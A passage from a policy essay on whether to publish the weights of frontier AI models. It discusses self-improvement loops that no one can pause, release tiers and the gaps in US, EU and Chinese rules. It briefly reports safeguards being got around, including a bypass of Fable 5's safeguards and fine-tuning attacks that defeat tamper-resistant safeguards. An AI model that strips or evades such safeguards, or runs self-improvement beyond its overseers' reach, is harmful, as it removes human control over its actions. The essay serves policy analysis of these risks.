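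The most important argument about self-improvement is that nobody can pause a loop running on private computers. Zvi points out that open-weight models cannot have a kill switch and that the AI Kill Switch Act covers only hosted ones. Publication could also undermine an agreement to slow down. If one leading company published a frontier model and then all of them paused for six months, anyone with enough chips could continue from that model during the pause.

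The best reply to concerns about publishing these weights is that few people have enough chips to use them for recursive self-improvement. Self-improvement loops run by outsiders have so far levelled off early, and a regulator could monitor large data centres instead of the weights. This argument is convincing for the open-weight models of 2026, none of which is known to have trained a successor from scratch. It will become less convincing as algorithms improve and the same research needs fewer chips. A developer who publishes weights today also has to consider what people could do with them in several years, with better hardware and harnesses.

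Better research abilities make uncontrolled self-improvement more dangerous, but they also make it worse to be shut out of the best models. Publishing a model's weights makes sense while the model adds little to what people can already do. For a model that could run most of its successor's development on rented chips, the risk of an irreversible mistake seems to outweigh the gain in independence, as long as outsiders can get hosted access on fair terms.

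### Policies between full release and none

Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when or how to publish advanced models. They propose tiers of release, in which a developer earns more openness by assessing the risks rigorously and demonstrating that the model is safe. A government or developer could combine several of these policies:

| Policy | Does it work? | Does it bind developers abroad? |
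|---|---|---|
| Delay until defences are in place | It gives defenders time, if they use it | No |
| Staged access | It works for hosted models, but weights can leak | No |
| Capability threshold | Little evidence yet for weights | Only those that need the domestic market |
| Test of added risk | Useful for a single release, but small increases add up | No, and foreign releases weaken it |
| Filtered training data | Promising in biology, but a poor fit for AI research | No |
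| Safeguards meant to survive modification | Not reliably so far | No |
| Duties on hosts | They can stop much commercial use, but not private copies | Indirectly, through hosts at home |

Something like a delay has already been tried. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, so defenders had about five months' warning before GLM-5.3 came close to its hacking ability. Only some of those defenders could use Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own systems. Anthropic could not extend the warning period because Z.ai decided when to publish GLM-5.3.

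The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American developers the antitrust exemption they want, to cooperate against theft and other security threats, in exchange for releasing capable open-weight models at predictable intervals. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The institute concedes that few models may be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and possible to release without exposing the developers' trade secrets. There may be even fewer if the evaluation covers the ability to do AI research, since the coding skills that customers want are also useful for building AI.

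Staged access goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released four sizes of its GPT-2 model over nine months and looked for misuse between releases. It found little, but GPT-2 was too weak to test the approach well. Sharing weights with a limited group is risky because one member can leak them, as happened with Meta's first Llama model. Offering the model as a hosted service for some months first is safer, because the developer can learn from public use before taking the irreversible step of publishing the weights.

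A test of added risk measures how much more harm people could do with a new model than with those they already have. Anthropic used this reasoning after a report that someone had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* says that every other model the company tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could also demonstrate how to exploit the flaw in question. For AI research, an evaluator could give two teams the same problem and chips, let one use the new model and the other the best existing open-weight model, and compare their progress.

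The weakness of this test is that small increases compound. If every release may add 5% to the danger, twelve releases add 80%. One careless developer can also lower the standard for everyone. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a company is exempt from the commitment to protect a model against theft if a more capable model is already available for download. This exemption makes sense for each model separately, but it means that a release in China can reduce the code's requirements for a company in Europe.

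Filtering removes dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models stayed weak in this field even after further training on 300 million tokens of such texts, and their other abilities did not get worse. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt. Filtering would not work nearly as well against self-improvement, because a developer would have to remove much of the programming, mathematics and machine learning that make a model useful.

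Other researchers have tried to train safeguards that resist later changes to the model. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that their method withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues then found that small changes to the attack, sometimes just a different random starting point, could defeat such methods. A self-improvement loop that retrains a model for weeks would be a much harder test.

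Regulators can best control foreign models through the companies that host them. The Manhattan Institute notes that cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft can offer Chinese open-weight models to their customers. An American law could require those companies to withdraw a dangerous model, wherever its developer is based.

### Hassabis's standards body and Kimi K3

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on FINRA, a private organisation that supervises stockbrokers under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the money. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that independent members would hold a majority on the board.

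The body would choose a set of benchmarks and treat any model above certain scores as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rules could apply to open and closed models from any country, but weaker models would be exempt. If necessary, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

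Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3 in the same week and published its weights later that month. Free Systems' *Self-Regulation Meets the Open-Weight Problem*, whose author had proposed a similar body in April, argues that self-regulation needs broad participation so that those who stay out do not gain an advantage. The essay describes K3 as nearly as powerful as Fable 5 on a range of coding tasks, but without its guardrails. British and American government tests later found K3 well behind the best American models in hacking. Still, Moonshot had published a powerful model without taking any of the steps Hassabis wanted.

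Hassabis's plan gives foreign developers little reason to take part. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* identifies access to the American market as the only incentive he offers, and notes that China wants a global AI organisation open to every country instead of one led by the United States. Market access matters less to a company that publishes its weights than to one that sells a hosted service, since Americans can still download the weights. American cloud companies would probably refuse to host a model that had failed the tests, so the plan would have some effect even on developers who ignored it.

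Two features of the plan also suit hosted models better than open ones. Hassabis expects developers to work with the body on serious flaws found after release, but a developer cannot repair copies it does not control. The body would also update its thresholds as AI improves. If they rose with the frontier, an open-weight model could reach a level considered dangerous a year earlier and still be exempt. The body could avoid this by setting fixed thresholds for particular dangers, such as the ability to do a certain amount of AI research, and applying them to any model that someone wanted to publish.

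### Policy in the United States, the EU and China

The first American attempt to control exports of model weights exempted published weights, because officials judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks at the time. The rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for the whole world. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

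The administration has since treated open weights leniently as well. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that provides for government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the plan for these reviews, which the White House showed companies in August, exempts open models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the government would ask only for closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, but might review open-weight models later if their abilities jumped.

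Exempting open-weight models from review before release gets the order of risk wrong. Review is more valuable for these models because their developers cannot correct a mistake after release. The exemption makes sense only as long as open-weight models are much less capable than the models under review. Discussing the FRONTIER Act, Zvi argues more broadly that a law cannot both prevent catastrophes and let people publish any open model they like, whatever the government decides.

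The administration worries more about where open-weight models come from. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed a possible ban on Chinese models in July and shared the open letter. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put the developers of these models on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign companies. A listing would make it harder for a developer to buy chips, but would not remove weights that people had already downloaded. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials have also discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Disclosure might embarrass some companies, but it would not make any model safer.

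A ban would also be costly for customers. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm a16z that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. The paper advises Britain not to copy any American ban, since British companies that cannot afford the big American developers' fees would suffer most.

The EU allows open weights but applies its rules on systemic risk to the largest open-weight models. The European Commission can order such a model off the market, but this would not remove copies that people have already made.

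China still encourages developers to publish weights. In a speech in July 2026, President Xi Jinping praised openness in AI but also called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Free Systems suggests that China might cooperate on safety if it saw published models as a severe danger. That is possible, but Xi also warned against applying the idea of national security too broadly to AI, and Chinese developers gain customers and influence abroad by publishing. Any limit on publishing the weights of models that can do AI research would need China's agreement to work for long, because most leading open-weight developers are there.
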